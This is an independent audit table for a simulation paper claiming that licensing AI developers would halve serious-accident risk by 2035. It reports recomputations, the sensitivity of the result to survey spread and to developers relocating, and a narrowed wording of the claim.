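| Claim | "Licensing AI developers would halve the chance of a serious AI accident by 2035, from 12% to 6%" (abstract, version 2, March 2026) |
| Intended use | Evidence for a licensing bill |
| Model | Ten developers, each with an independent 0.14% chance of an accident per year for nine years; licensing halves that chance; 10,000 runs per policy |
| Auditors | Two economists with no links to the authors; a parliamentary committee paid them |
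| Agreed before the rerun | Replay: every printed digit matches. New seeds: within 1 percentage point. Ranking: licensing stays ahead even if up to half of the developers move abroad and their original risk doubles |

| Check | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | 1 − 0.9986^90 = 11.8%; 1 − 0.9993^90 = 6.1% | Match |
| Replay with the same seed | All printed digits agree | Match |
| New seeds, 10,000 runs per policy | 11.6% and 6.3% | Within tolerance |
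| Code tracing | One line halves each developer's risk; the paper gives no source for this | The main result is an assumption |
| Closed check of the expert survey behind the 0.14% | The median is correct, but the middle half of the 28 answers runs from 0.03% to 0.9% | The risk without licensing could be anywhere from 3% to 56% |
| Developers move abroad | 11.3% if three move, 13.0% if four move | The ranking reverses at four |

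| Conclusion | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Calculation supported; claim not accepted as worded |
| Wording the evidence supports | "If licensing halved each developer's risk, and no more than three of ten moved abroad and doubled theirs, a serious accident would be less likely than without licensing" |
| Not checked | Whether the 28 experts are representative; whether accidents at different developers are independent |
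| Needed for the original claim | Data on how far licensing has reduced accidents in comparable industries, and on how many firms moved |
| Authors' reply | They accept the new wording but consider four departures unlikely, because large data centres are hard to move |
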